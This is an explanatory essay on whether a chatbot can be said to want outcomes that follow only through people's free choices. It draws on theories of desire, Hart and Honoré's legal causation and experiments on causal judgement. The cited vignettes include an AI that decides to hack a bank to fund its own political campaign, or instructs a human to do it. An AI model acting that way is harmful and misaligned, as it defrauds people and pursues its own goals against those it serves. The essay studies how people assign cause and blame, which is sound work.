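# Intervening human choices between AI-generated text and its consequences in the world

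## The question, and the argument from intervening choices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. Most of that text affects the world outside the conversation only when a person reads it and decides to act. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do with her savings. The chatbot recommends a fund, and after thinking it over, she invests in it.

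Her decision is an *intervening choice*, meaning a person's decision that comes after someone else's act (here, the model's text) and without which the outcome would not have followed. The legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens* ("new intervening act") holds that some later acts relieve an earlier actor of causal responsibility. A less familiar question is whether something similar applies to wanting. If the woman bought F because she decided to, can anyone still point to the purchase as something the model wanted?

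Claims that a given system wants a given outcome are *desire attributions*. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2026), explains why they matter. It points out that much of the worry about powerful AI is about systems pursuing goals that conflict with humanity's, which assumes that the systems have goals. It adds that, on one important account, a thing can be harmed because its desires can be satisfied or frustrated.

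### Wanting as a disposition

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account ties desire to action. In its simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A disposition is enough because people often want things they are making no effort to get. Someone may crave a mango but not feel like going to the shop, though she would get one if it were more convenient. But the simple version wrongly counts some tendencies as desires. A woman who stutters has a tendency to act so as to stutter, and presumably she doesn't want to. Defenders of the account therefore tend to add beliefs, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about.

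Several writers on AI quote Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition of desire, including Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) in *AI Wellbeing*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) in *Going Whole Hog*, and Goldstein and Levinstein. To desire that P, where P is a state of affairs such as the woman's owning F, is to be disposed "to act in ways that would tend to bring it about ..." if one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true. Stalnaker defines believing that P as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and the rest of one's beliefs were true. Because each definition depends on the other, an observer has to assign beliefs and desires together, in a way that makes sense of the whole pattern of behaviour. Accounts of this kind are called *dispositional theories of desire*.

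The definition doesn't require the model to succeed. Suppose the model represents the woman as someone who generally follows sensible advice. The test is whether its text would tend to lead to the purchase if that were true. The model could have wanted her to buy even if she turns out to be stubborn and leaves her money in the bank.

The phrase "bring about" determines what the desire is for. When the chatbot recommends F, words appear on a screen, the woman reads them, she comes to think well of F, she buys it, and a fund manager somewhere collects a fee. Any of these events could be what the model was after, and under the theory, the answer depends on which ones its behaviour would tend to bring about across many different circumstances. The purchase and the fee are both candidates if "bring about" covers the whole sequence, but neither is if it stops where the woman starts to decide.

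Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the phrase "bring about" broadly. One of their examples comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and populated with language agents (language models inside a larger program that stores memories and plans). One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count all this as part of a disposition to bring about a successful party, even though the party needed guests, who were other agents with their own plans.

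### Text as a kind of action

All of this assumes that a system that only produces text is acting. Dispositional theorists generally count speech as action, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini interpret "act" to include verbal behaviour. Cappelen and Dever argue more bluntly that models answer questions and that answering is something one does. Once a system has both beliefs and actions, they add, Stalnaker's account makes it fairly easy to argue that it has desires too.

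The philosopher of language J. L. Austin distinguished three things a speaker can do with words: the bare act of saying something (locutionary), what one does *in* saying it (illocutionary) and what one does *by* saying it (perlocutionary). Keith Frankish (2024) applies the distinction to chatbots in *What are large language models doing?* In the savings case, the three acts would be writing that F is a good fund, recommending F, and convincing the woman to buy it. Frankish notes that speakers have more control over the second kind of act than the third. Saying the right words to a hearer who understands them is enough to give advice, but the speaker has to wait and see whether the advice convinces anybody. The woman's choice comes between the recommendation and its effect.

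*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) makes the same distinction. It treats illocutionary acts as the system's behaviour and perlocutionary effects as the real-world impacts of that behaviour, and it separates impacts that occur as the text appears from those that come later, as the purchase does. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes disagreement over whether language models can perform such acts. Some authors deny that they can genuinely perform speech acts at all, and others would allow them only assertions, which would exclude recommending.

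Goldstein and Levinstein describe the doubt in terms of affordances, the actions open to a system. A pure language model has no body and can only produce text, which at first glance does not look like a way to do anything complex. They first reply that this limit is easily removed, because engineers have already connected language models to robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can find a bag of potato chips on a counter and pick it up when asked. Their second reply applies even to models that only produce text. Much of what people do now is done in writing, and Goldstein and Levinstein see no barrier to an imagined human having beliefs and desires even if that person's every action is a piece of text.

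For evidence they turn to games. Mei and colleagues, in 2024, had ChatGPT models play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, with nothing for either if the answer is no. The older model, ChatGPT-3, tended to make higher offers as proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it tended to ask for a smaller share as responder once it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. (An offer in this game earns its maker something only if the other player decides to accept, so the payoff waits on someone else's choice here too.)

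Goldstein and Levinstein leave it "genuinely open" whether models have desires. Coding agents, which break a job into parts, write and test code and try again when a plan fails, look like good candidates. But a user's prompt sets such an agent's goals, each session starts afresh, and training may have produced tendencies that vary with the prompt rather than a unified set of goals. The objection they take most seriously is instability. If a chatbot recommends F to a woman who asks about her "savings" and a different fund to one who asks about her "nest egg", it is hard to say that it wants people to buy F. However, each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own desires, or one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied answers.

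The example of a person who acts only in text is useful because her letters change very little unless somebody reads them and acts on them. The reply about affordances answers a worry about how many different things such a person, or a model, can do, which is a separate question from how far the effects of those actions reach.

Frankish's doubts start earlier, with what the model wants. To be generous, Frankish adopts a theory on which behaviour alone can settle what a system believes and wants, and grants language models a great many beliefs. But the desires we should ascribe to a system are those it ought to have given its needs, and a model has no needs that informing or persuading people would meet. That leaves a single desire, to play what Frankish calls the chat game, which consists of producing replies that are cooperative by human conversational standards. On this view the chatbot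 was making a move in that game, not recommending F. Frankish calls models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and almost no desires. If so, the model did not want the woman to buy, and that would be equally true if she had bought on impulse instead of thinking it over.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys the wider dispute, in which positions range from dismissing such attributions as a category mistake to taking them literally. It reports Patrick Butlin's distinction between being an agent and having desires. On his view, a system is an agent if it selects outputs for their value in reaching a goal. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning, which most systems whose designers specify their goals have not done.

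### The argument

Someone can accept that text can be action and that a model could, at least in principle, want things, and still make the argument from intervening choices. The argument is an objection to the link between what the model wants and what happens after someone has read the text.

The idea that a human intermediary makes a difference is already common in work on AI governance. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list "directness of impact", the degree to which a system affects the world without human mediation, among four characteristics that increase its agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. It places the first kind in "mediated environments", where a system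 can influence the outside world only through human intermediaries. On its 0-to-5 efficacy scale, a system with comprehensive control rates 5 in a physical environment and 4 in a mediated one.

Those scales measure power and risk. The *intervening-choice argument* concerns desire, and it treats the human in the middle as a good deal more than a one-point deduction:

1. To want an outcome is to have a disposition to bring it about.
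2. An agent does not bring about what lies beyond a break in the causal chain that begins with its act.
3. A free, deliberate and informed human act is such a break.
4. A chatbot's text reaches the world only through such acts.
5. So the outcomes that follow do not show what the model wants.

Premise 1 states the dispositional theory without Stalnaker's clause about beliefs, which is left out for brevity. Premise 3 borrows the test that H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, writing on causation in the law, used to identify the later human acts that end an earlier actor's causal responsibility. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) remarks that reasoning of this kind often seems strange to philosophers and very natural to legal theorists. Premise 2 connects Premises 1 and 3 by applying an idea about where causal chains end to the phrase "bring about". The phrase therefore has to mean the same thing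 in Premises 1 and 2, though some philosophers would object to reading it so strictly in Premise 1.

The argument applies to the savings case as follows. Nobody forced the woman, she took her time, and she knew what she was buying. By premise 3, her purchase breaks the chain, so by premise 2, the model did not bring the purchase about. If the model had wanted the purchase, it would have been disposed to bring it about, but it did not exercise any such disposition in writing the recommendation. Premise 4 extends this result from the purchase of fund F to everything else readers do with a chatbot's text.

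Premise 4 also limits the argument to text that people read and then act on. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the authority that people delegate to AI systems as ranging from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct changes in the state of the world. If the woman had linked the chatbot to her brokerage account and left it to place orders, no decision of hers would have come between its output and the purchase of F, and the argument would not apply. If it had filled in the order and she had clicked "approve", she would still have made a choice, though a minimal one.

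### Three claims and two conclusions

"She decided for herself" can suggest that the model was not responsible for the purchase, did not cause it, or did not want it. These are different claims, but people easily confuse them.

If the woman had never heard of F and would not have bought it otherwise, the recommendation was a *but-for cause* of the purchase, meaning the purchase would not have happened without it. Legal liability requires a *legal cause*, which is a but-for cause that the law also treats as close enough to the harm to justify holding someone liable. So a person who denies that the model caused the purchase may be denying that the recommendation was a but-for cause or only that it was a legal cause, and the first denial is much harder to defend.

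Causing an outcome is also different from wanting it, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a human adviser, in the chatbot's place, writes to the woman recommending F in the hope of earning a commission. The letter never arrives, but she buys F anyway because her sister likes it. The adviser wanted the purchase but did not cause it. Now suppose a newspaper's list of recommended funds includes F because of a misprint for E. The misprint causes a reader to buy F, though nobody at the paper wanted that.

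Responsibility is a separate question from causing or wanting. Chan and colleagues stress that calling a system an agent does not shift any moral responsibility from humans to the system, and they compare this to the law holding employers liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. A court could decide whether the company behind the chatbot must pay for the woman's losses without forming a view about what the model wanted. People who make the intervening-choice argument treat a rule about responsibility as a rule about causation, then use it to draw a conclusion about what the model wanted.

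That last claim has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, outcomes reached through readers' free choices *cannot* manifest a model's desires. This is a claim about what it is to want something, so the number of cases makes no difference. If ten thousand people asked a model about their savings, and all of them thought it over and bought F, their purchases would still manifest no desire of the model's. Anyone who accepts the first four premises as they stand is committed to the strong version.

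The weak conclusion is that such outcomes are *poorer evidence* of what a model wants than outcomes it produces directly. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and the woman's own aims readily explain her purchase. She wants money for her old age, and F looked like a sensible way to get it. She might well have bought it on the word of a system with no stake in whether she did. Poor evidence can add up, however, so on this version the ten thousand purchases together could provide some evidence of what the model wants. The weak conclusion also doesn't depend on premise 3. Someone who thinks the model caused the purchase as surely as if it had placed the order itself can still accept it.

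## Hart and Honoré on causing harm and giving people reasons

The test in premise 3 comes from Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985). Hart and Honoré thought that when a court picks one of the many factors a harm depended on and calls it the cause, it is often using the same concept that people use outside court when they ask why the car won't start. Many American legal scholars at the time held instead that courts face only one factual question about causation: whether the defendant's act was a but-for cause of the harm. They regarded anything else judges said about "proximate" or "legal" causes as a policy decision about who should pay.

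Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, finds two projects in Hart and Honoré's book. One is to describe the ordinary concept of a cause. The other is to show that the law's concept rests on the ordinary one, which Lipton calls the "shared concept claim". The intervening-choice argument depends on the first project. If judges had invented the rule about free choices to limit damages, it would be odd to expect that rule to determine what a chatbot causes.

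### Causes and background conditions

Someone drops a lit match, and a house burns down. The match and the oxygen in the air are both but-for causes of the fire, but anyone investigating it will say that the match caused it. Hart and Honoré call the oxygen a *mere condition*. The same amount was present the day before, when nothing happened, so it doesn't explain why the house burned down that night. They think a factor counts as a cause, and not a mere condition, only if it is a voluntary human act or something abnormal.

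What counts as abnormal depends on the setting. Thomson (1987), in *Causality and Rights*, gives the example of a laboratory that keeps one area free of oxygen for an experiment. If oxygen gets in and a fire follows, the oxygen caused that fire. What counts as abnormal also depends on who is asking. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, an Indian peasant attributes a famine to drought, while the World Food Authority attributes it to the government's failure to build up reserves. Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, argues that these attributions involve value judgements. The Authority compares the government's conduct with what governments in its position generally do, or ought to do, while the peasant expects very little of it.

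In the savings case, the woman had money to invest and the fund was open to new customers, but these are mere conditions. The recommendation looks more like the match, since it was how she first heard of F.

### Where the tracing stops

Causes have effects, which have further effects. According to Hart and Honoré, people stop tracing these effects back to whoever started them when they reach a voluntary act or a coincidence.

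To illustrate the role of voluntary acts, Hart and Honoré imagine that A throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to go out when B, who has no connection with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the whole forest burns. Hart and Honoré say that B caused the forest fire and A did not, though there would have been no forest fire without A's cigarette. They add that this holds even if A intended the forest to burn. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, people would trace the damage to A's cigarette, because breezes are a common part of the setting.

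In Hart and Honoré's example of a coincidence, A punches B, who falls to the ground stunned, and at that moment a tree falls and kills B. A caused the bruises but not the death. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, a set of course notes, explains that this is a coincidence because the combination of punch and tree was very unlikely, it made an important difference to the result, nobody contrived it, and the punch did not bring the tree down. If A had pushed B under the tree hoping it would fall, the death would not be a coincidence, however unlikely it was. A weakness that B already had also doesn't stop A from being the cause. If B dies from the punch because of a rare heart condition, A has caused the death.

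As Dray describes the resulting pattern, we trace a series of events back *to* a voluntary act but not *through* it. Suppose a man who knows that a hurricane is coming secretly weakens the bracing of his neighbour's roof. An investigator will look past the weak bracing to the man who weakened it, and will normally stop there.

An act has to be fully voluntary to stop the tracing. The MIT notes exclude acts done without muscle control, consciousness or knowledge, under duress, or without a fair choice. Hart and Honoré call the remaining acts "free, deliberate, and informed". But the sentence containing that phrase, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes in full, is narrower than premise 3. It covers a second person who "intends to exploit the situation created by the first" and who is not acting in concert with the first. Hart and Honoré write that such a person's intervention *normally*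 relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The man with the petrol fits this description. A woman who asks a chatbot for advice and takes it fits much less well, because she is doing what the chatbot suggested rather than exploiting a situation that somebody else left behind.

### "He broke it"

Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, quotes the passage in which Hart and Honoré explain why a person's choice should have a power that a breeze lacks. They begin with cases so simple that people don't talk about causes. When someone handles an object and it changes, onlookers say "He pushed it", "He bent it" or "He broke it". Steward calls these *simple doings*.

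Cases like the dropped match are one step away from direct handling. The man who dropped the match never touched the roof that fell in, but only dry wood, air and other things that are usually there came between the match and the roof. Hart and Honoré think that people understand this as a long-range version of handling, in which he burned the house down much as he might have broken a plate. The comparison fails when the result depends on what another person decides to do, or on a wild coincidence. In such cases, they write, "the outcome cannot be represented as a mere extension of the initiating action".

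The savings case shows why this is appealing. Someone who pressed the woman's finger onto the "buy" button would be handling her like an object. If someone knocked over a computer and it sent an order by itself, they would be causing a purchase from a distance. A recommendation differs from both because nothing happens until she decides what to do about it.

As Steward points out, though, Hart and Honoré give no argument for treating simple doings as separate from causation. Many philosophers of action now think that acting is always causing, so that to break a plate is to cause it to break. Steward defends a version of this view on which agents, and not only events, can be causes. If acting is always causing, direct handling is already a case of causing, not something separate on which people model their idea of it. The analogy might still describe how people think, but it would not show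 that anything in the world ends when B picks up the petrol.

Thomson reads Hart and Honoré's whole theory as a description of when people will *say* that one thing caused another, not of a distinction in nature between causes and conditions. On this reading, people who ask what caused a fire mostly want an explanation or somebody to blame, and only an answer that provides one will satisfy them. This would be awkward for the intervening-choice argument, because Premise 2 is about what an agent brings about, and a rule about which answers satisfy people who ask for causes doesn't obviously settle that.

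### Giving a reason and giving an opportunity

Hart and Honoré distinguish causing harm from two other relations between one person's act and the harm that follows. In both, the harm depends on a second person's choice. In one, the first person gives the second a reason to act, and in the other, an opportunity.

The first is inducement. A induces B to do something when B knows what A has said or done and acts on it as at least one of their reasons. Both conditions are necessary. If the human adviser's letter about F never arrives, the adviser has not induced the woman to buy, because she doesn't know of the advice. If she reads the letter but buys F only because her sister likes it, the adviser still hasn't induced her, because the advice was no part of her reason.

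B's choice need not be defective to meet these conditions. According to the MIT notes, even a fully voluntary act may leave the causal chain intact if A gave B good reason for it by bribing, advising or persuading. In such cases, people naturally speak of A "procuring" or "inducing" what B did. A hired killer may be calm, well informed and under no pressure, but nobody thinks this clears the person who paid.

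Honoré returned to these relations in 2005, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. He observes that people naturally say A *caused* B to act when A deceives or coerces B, but not when A only advises or encourages B, though he thinks advice and encouragement resemble causing in some respects. He also notes that advice can contribute to a decision even if nobody can show that the person would have decided differently without it. People usually have several reasons for what they do, and often all anyone knows is that together the reasons were enough. Inducement therefore isn't simply a weaker form of ordinary causing. If the woman was already leaning towards F, the recommendation may have been part of her reason for buying without being a but-for cause of the purchase.

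There may be a further motive for distinguishing causing harm from giving people reasons. Steward reports that for Hart and Honoré, every particular case of causing must be an instance of some generalisation, such as that matches start fires, even if a rough one with many exceptions. Human decisions are harder to fit under such generalisations, an objection that Honoré's entry records. But someone who doesn't suppose that people generally buy what chatbots recommend can still truthfully say that the woman bought F because the chatbot recommended it.

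Giving someone an opportunity is different from giving them a reason. An unlocked car makes theft easier, but it isn't the thief's reason for wanting a car. When one person only gives another the opportunity to do harm, Hart and Honoré usually treat the second person's act as ending the first person's responsibility. In one case they discuss, someone carelessly leaves a lift shaft open and unguarded, and a boy who knows the lift isn't there pretends to be the operator and invites a man to step in. They say the boy's act cuts off the careless person's responsibility for the man's injuries. They make an exception for an opportunity "known to be commonly exploited", as when someone leaves a car unlocked overnight where car theft is rife. The owner's carelessness then remains a cause of the loss.

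How much responsibility these relations can carry depends on the branch of law. In criminal law, if A pays B to kill someone, B is the *principal* and A is an *accomplice*, and both can be guilty. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains the traditional reasoning, which is that B's free choice leaves a gap between A and the death, and the rules on accomplices bridge it for certain kinds of influence, such as counselling and procuring. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, denies that there is a gap. On this account accomplices make a causal contribution like anyone else, but they make it through what principals do. (The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected more generally to the idea that a voluntary act cannot itself have a cause in someone else's act.)

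Honoré lists advising, encouraging, misinforming and providing opportunities among the grounds on which courts often hold people responsible outside criminal law. People who provide opportunities are usually accused of negligence, so a court asks how likely it was that somebody would take advantage. In his later draft of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, John Gardner suggests that people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they merely give them an opportunity.

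So a person can be responsible for harm without having caused it in Hart and Honoré's narrow sense, and can also cause harm without being responsible for it. Dray repeats their example of a New Yorker who carelessly starts a fire at home that spreads down a row of houses. New York law made such a person pay only for the first neighbouring house, but Hart and Honoré insist that the person caused the damage to the others too.

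### The savings case in three versions

In the savings case, the chatbot takes the place of A. Suppose first that it recommends F. The woman reads the recommendation, thinks about it over a weekend and buys F, partly because of the recommendation. Her purchase is free, deliberate and informed, so on Hart and Honoré's account the chatbot didn't cause it in the way that a match causes a fire. But she knew of the recommendation and acted on it as a reason, so both conditions for inducement hold. Her weekend of thought made the choice deliberate, and it is also compatible with inducement, because weighing a recommendation is one way of acting on it as a reason.

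In the second version, she asks which funds accept small investors, and the chatbot gives her forty names in alphabetical order. She looks them up, sees that F has the lowest fees and buys it. The list gave her an opportunity, since she could hardly have bought a fund she didn't know existed, but no reason to choose F over the other thirty-nine. There is no sharp line between this version and the first. A list of three names, with F at the top and a note about its low fees, would be close to a recommendation.

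In the third version, a swindler asks the chatbot how F signs up new customers. It explains that someone from the fund telephones them and asks for a deposit. The swindler phones the woman, says he is from F and takes her savings. Two human acts now come between the text and the loss. The loss can be traced back through the woman's act, because he deceived her and so her choice wasn't informed. The tracing stops at the swindler's act, because he acted freely and meant to exploit what he had learned, and the chatbot had told him how to do it without giving him any reason to. The answer might change if swindlers were known to use such information regularly, because the case would then resemble the unlocked car.

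The reader's choice rules out causing in the narrow sense in the first two versions, and the swindler's choice does so in the third. Inducement remains only in the first. This makes premise 3 weaker than it looks. Hart and Honoré support the claim that a free, deliberate and informed act ends one relation between an earlier act and an outcome, but not that it ends every relation that matters. Giving advice is one of their examples of a relation that survives.

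Someone defending the intervening-choice argument can reply that inducing a purchase is still not "bringing it about". That may be true, but it is a claim about premise 2 that *Causation in the Law* doesn't make. People get much of what they want by persuading others, so anyone who thinks that wanting an outcome means being disposed to bring it about would have to explain why persuasion shouldn't count.

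### Honoré's later defence and Lipton's doubts

Honoré's 2005 entry also explains what it means to "break" a causal chain. He says the metaphor comes from explanation and doesn't describe a physical gap in the course of events. When people explain an outcome, they look for something that intruded on the normal run of things, and a later intrusion can explain the outcome better than an earlier one.

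Another reason he gives for stopping at later choices is that people's sense of who they are depends on it. A student who passes an exam would not have passed without a parent, a teacher, a doctor and whoever paid the grant. If all of them had an equal claim to the pass, it would no longer be specially the student's. This is a good reason to let the woman take the credit if F does well, but it has little to do with what anybody wanted. The pass is still the student's even if the teacher wanted it more than the student did and spent a year working towards it.

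Honoré reports two criticisms of the doctrine. The first is that its terms are too vague to decide hard cases, so a court applying them is really choosing whether to impose liability. The second is that nobody has shown that these terms, even if they are right for explaining an event, are right for assigning responsibility. The second criticism applies more strongly to the intervening-choice argument, which extends the same terms from assigning responsibility to working out what a system wants.

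Lipton doubts the method. Hart and Honoré remark that people are much better at telling causes from conditions than at explaining how they do it. Lipton concludes that any general model of the ordinary concept deserves less confidence than the particular judgements it is supposed to explain. A better way to find out whether the law shares the ordinary concept would be to compare the court's answer in actual cases with what people would say, as a jury might. Psychologists have since run experiments on such judgements. For premise 3, Lipton's conclusion implies that if people confidently say that a recommendation caused a purchase, their judgement should count for more than the model.

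Lipton also thinks the model gets some cases wrong. It leaves out normal causes. Pneumonia, for instance, is a common way for old people to die, but it still causes their deaths. The model also lets in some factors that aren't causes. For example, a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and then collides with a lorry at a junction. If he hadn't sped earlier, he would have reached the junction at a different moment and missed the lorry, but nobody would say the earlier speeding caused the crash. In the case of the open lift shaft, Lipton thinks people might well call the carelessness a cause of the injury while blaming the boy for it, especially if the boy wouldn't otherwise have found a way to do harm.

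In place of Hart and Honoré's requirements, Lipton proposes that a but-for cause counts as a cause in ordinary thought if it made the effect significantly more likely and marks a difference between what happened and some alternative the speaker has in mind. The earlier speeding doesn't count because it didn't make a collision more likely. Lipton calls this a preliminary sketch and admits that such judgements depend on which other facts people treat as given. The proposal has no special rule for voluntary acts. If the recommendation made the woman much more likely to buy F, and explains why she bought F rather than some other fund, it was a cause of her purchase, even though she thought it over and decided for herself.

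## Experiments on how people judge causes when someone else chooses

Hart and Honoré claimed to describe how ordinary people think about causes, but their evidence was mostly their own sense of English usage. Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that critics could therefore reply that they had only described how lawyers talk. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton called their definition of a voluntary act "a remarkable departure from ordinary usage", but Summers points out that she had no data on ordinary usage either.

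Experimental psychologists have studied how people judge causes when someone else chooses. They usually give people a short story, called a *vignette*, and ask how much each person or event in it caused the outcome. Then they change a detail and see whether the answers change.

### Deliberate acts and natural events

McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains of events that end badly. One of their stories came from Hart and Honoré's example of burning bracken. They varied whether a person or lightning started the fire, and whether a person or the wind revived it. As Hart and Honoré had predicted, participants rated a person who fanned the flames as a more important cause than the wind, and a person who started the fire as a more important cause than lightning.

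In *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) used stories about a car, an avalanche and a train to test whether people favour the human act only because it makes the outcome more probable. A person with petrol, for example, is more likely to burn down a forest than a breeze is. Summers reports that people still preferred the voluntary cause when both kinds of cause made the outcome equally probable. This counts slightly against Lipton's proposal, which has no special rule for voluntary acts. It counts only slightly because Lipton was asking which factors are causes at all, and people can prefer one cause to another while accepting both as causes.

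Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, varied whether an event was an intentional act, an unintentional act or a physical event, and where it came in the chain. Participants rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events. They also gave higher causal ratings to events with foreseeable results and to events closer to the outcome. The man with the petrol and the woman who bought F both acted intentionally and last, so these findings suggest that people would rate the man with the petrol as more causal than the man with the cigarette, and would rate the woman's choice as highly causal too.

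The evidence for the exact words "free, deliberate, and informed" is patchier. Summers finds support for "informed", since people are less inclined to name someone as the cause if that person didn't know what they were doing. Experiments conflict on whether "deliberate" means the person must have intended the actual result, and Hart and Honoré changed their own minds about this between editions. Summers found no experiments on "free", as of 2018, in which panic or a sense of duty limited someone's choice.

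People's causal judgements also depend on whether anyone broke a rule. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave participants a story in which a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. Both had done what they usually did, so Hart and Honoré's idea of abnormality has to cover breaking rules as well as doing something unusual.

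Psychologists disagree about why. Some think that a broken rule makes it easier to imagine things going differently. Others think that people blame the professor first and then adjust their view of the cause to match. If the second group is right, causality ratings partly measure blame.

Judges often say that legal causation is a matter of common sense. Summers concludes that the experiments give scholars hypotheses about what that common sense is, which they can check against decided cases. The experiments don't establish that courts reason this way, or that they should. If blame does affect causal judgements, Summers thinks judges have a reason to be careful, because a party's past convictions or manner in the witness box could influence a finding about causation without anyone noticing.

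### When one person tells another what to do

Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* that the bracken fire isn't a true causal chain, because neither person prompts the other. A chatbot that recommends a fund does prompt the person who buys it, so experiments on prompting are a better guide to the savings case.

An earlier paper from the same group, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado's *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (2024), reports three such experiments. In the first, 90 British participants read about Adam, who gives Ben specific instructions for attacking Veronica. Ben attacks her and she dies. Ben says he wouldn't have done it without Adam's instructions, and Adam says that Ben's actions were the main cause. Participants rated each man's causal responsibility from 0 to 100, giving Ben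 an average of 89.9 and Adam 75.0. The average blame ratings were closer, at 91.0 for Ben and 83.4 for Adam.

Adam's 75 is what we would expect from Hart and Honoré's account of inducement. Adam gave Ben a reason to act, and people still hold Adam responsible even though Ben was the one who acted. The result conflicts with a rule that Ben's choice ends Adam's causal role.

In the second experiment, some participants read a version in which Veronica survives with a permanently damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall downstairs. They rated both men somewhat less responsible, though still above 75 on average. Cheung and colleagues conclude that later causes that are hard to foresee "weaken, but do not break, the chain of causation".

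The third experiment varied what each man intended. Whether Ben meant to kill Veronica made no reliable difference to the ratings. When Adam wanted her dead, participants rated him 88.9 and Ben 91.8, too small a difference to be reliable. When Adam had only told Ben to "rough up" Veronica, they rated Adam 80.3 and Ben 95.4. By contrast, Cheung and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that when two people act independently, the earlier one's intentions usually have little effect on how people judge the cause. They extend the work to four studies in that paper and find that intention affects judgements more than closeness to the outcome does.

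### When an AI gives the instruction

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) put an AI into chains of this kind. In all their stories, a hack of hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. British and American participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the outcome, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution.

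In the first two studies, a user called Henry Brown gives the instruction and the AI does the hacking. When Henry only asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided to rob the bank, participants rated the AI at about 80 for causality in both studies, and Henry at 42 in one and 51 in the other. When Henry told the AI to break into the accounts, they rated him higher than the AI, at 82 to 62. Carro and Lagnado also tried a version in which Henry mentions wanting money for a political campaign and the AI then sets its own goal. The ratings, 78 for the AI and 48 for Henry, were almost the same as when Henry had asked for money.

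The third study swaps the roles, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a person acting on a chatbot's text. It had 160 participants in two groups. One group read that an AI told Henry to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank, and that Henry found the security flaws and transferred the money himself. The other group read that the AI told him only to "generate money quickly", and that Henry considered various options and chose hacking. Both groups read that the AI wanted the money to launch its own political campaign.

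When the AI named the crime, participants rated the AI 56 for causality and Henry 84. When Henry chose the crime, the AI's rating fell to 27 and Henry's rose to 93. These figures come from the appendix. The running text gives 57 and 83 for the first version and 25 and 92 for the second, but the 25 for causality is probably a copying error, since the text also gives 25 for the AI's blame. The table shows these results beside those for the original roles.

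| Who gave the instruction | What the instruction specified | Causality rating of the instructor | Causality rating of the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | The crime | 82.0 | 62.2 (AI) |
| Henry | Only making money | 50.9 | 79.5 (AI) |
| AI | The crime | 56.3 | 84.4 (Henry) |
| AI | Only making money | 27.4 | 92.7 (Henry) |

Participants rated an AI instructor about 25 points lower than Henry, a human who gave the same instruction. Both instructors' ratings were about 30 points lower when they left the choice of crime to the other party, so that reduction isn't specific to AI.

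Participants' estimates of what would have happened otherwise help to explain these ratings. When the AI named the crime, participants put the likelihood of the loss at 31 out of 100 without the AI's contribution and 29 without Henry's. They thought the loss depended about equally on the two, yet they rated the AI 28 points lower than Henry as a cause. Something other than but-for dependence must account for that gap, and an obvious candidate is that Henry made the decision. When Henry chose the crime, the estimates were 46 without the AI and 23 without Henry. Participants evidently thought he might well have robbed the bank without the AI, so part of the drop in the AI's rating from 56 to 27 may reflect a belief that its instruction mattered less.

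Carro and Lagnado suggest that autonomy explains this. An AI that receives an order may seem like a mechanism that passes it along, so people trace the result back to whoever gave the order. A human can refuse or do something else, and people don't usually need an AI's encouragement to think of committing a crime. This explanation resembles Hart and Honoré's view of why choices matter, except that it allows for degrees.

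The graded ratings are a problem for premise 3 of the intervening-choice argument, which says that a free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal chain. Henry's choice meets all three conditions in both versions of the third study. If it ended the AI's causal role, the AI should have scored close to zero both times. Its score of 27 in one version is low, and ratings varied widely between participants, so some probably did give it almost nothing, but it scored 56 in the other version.

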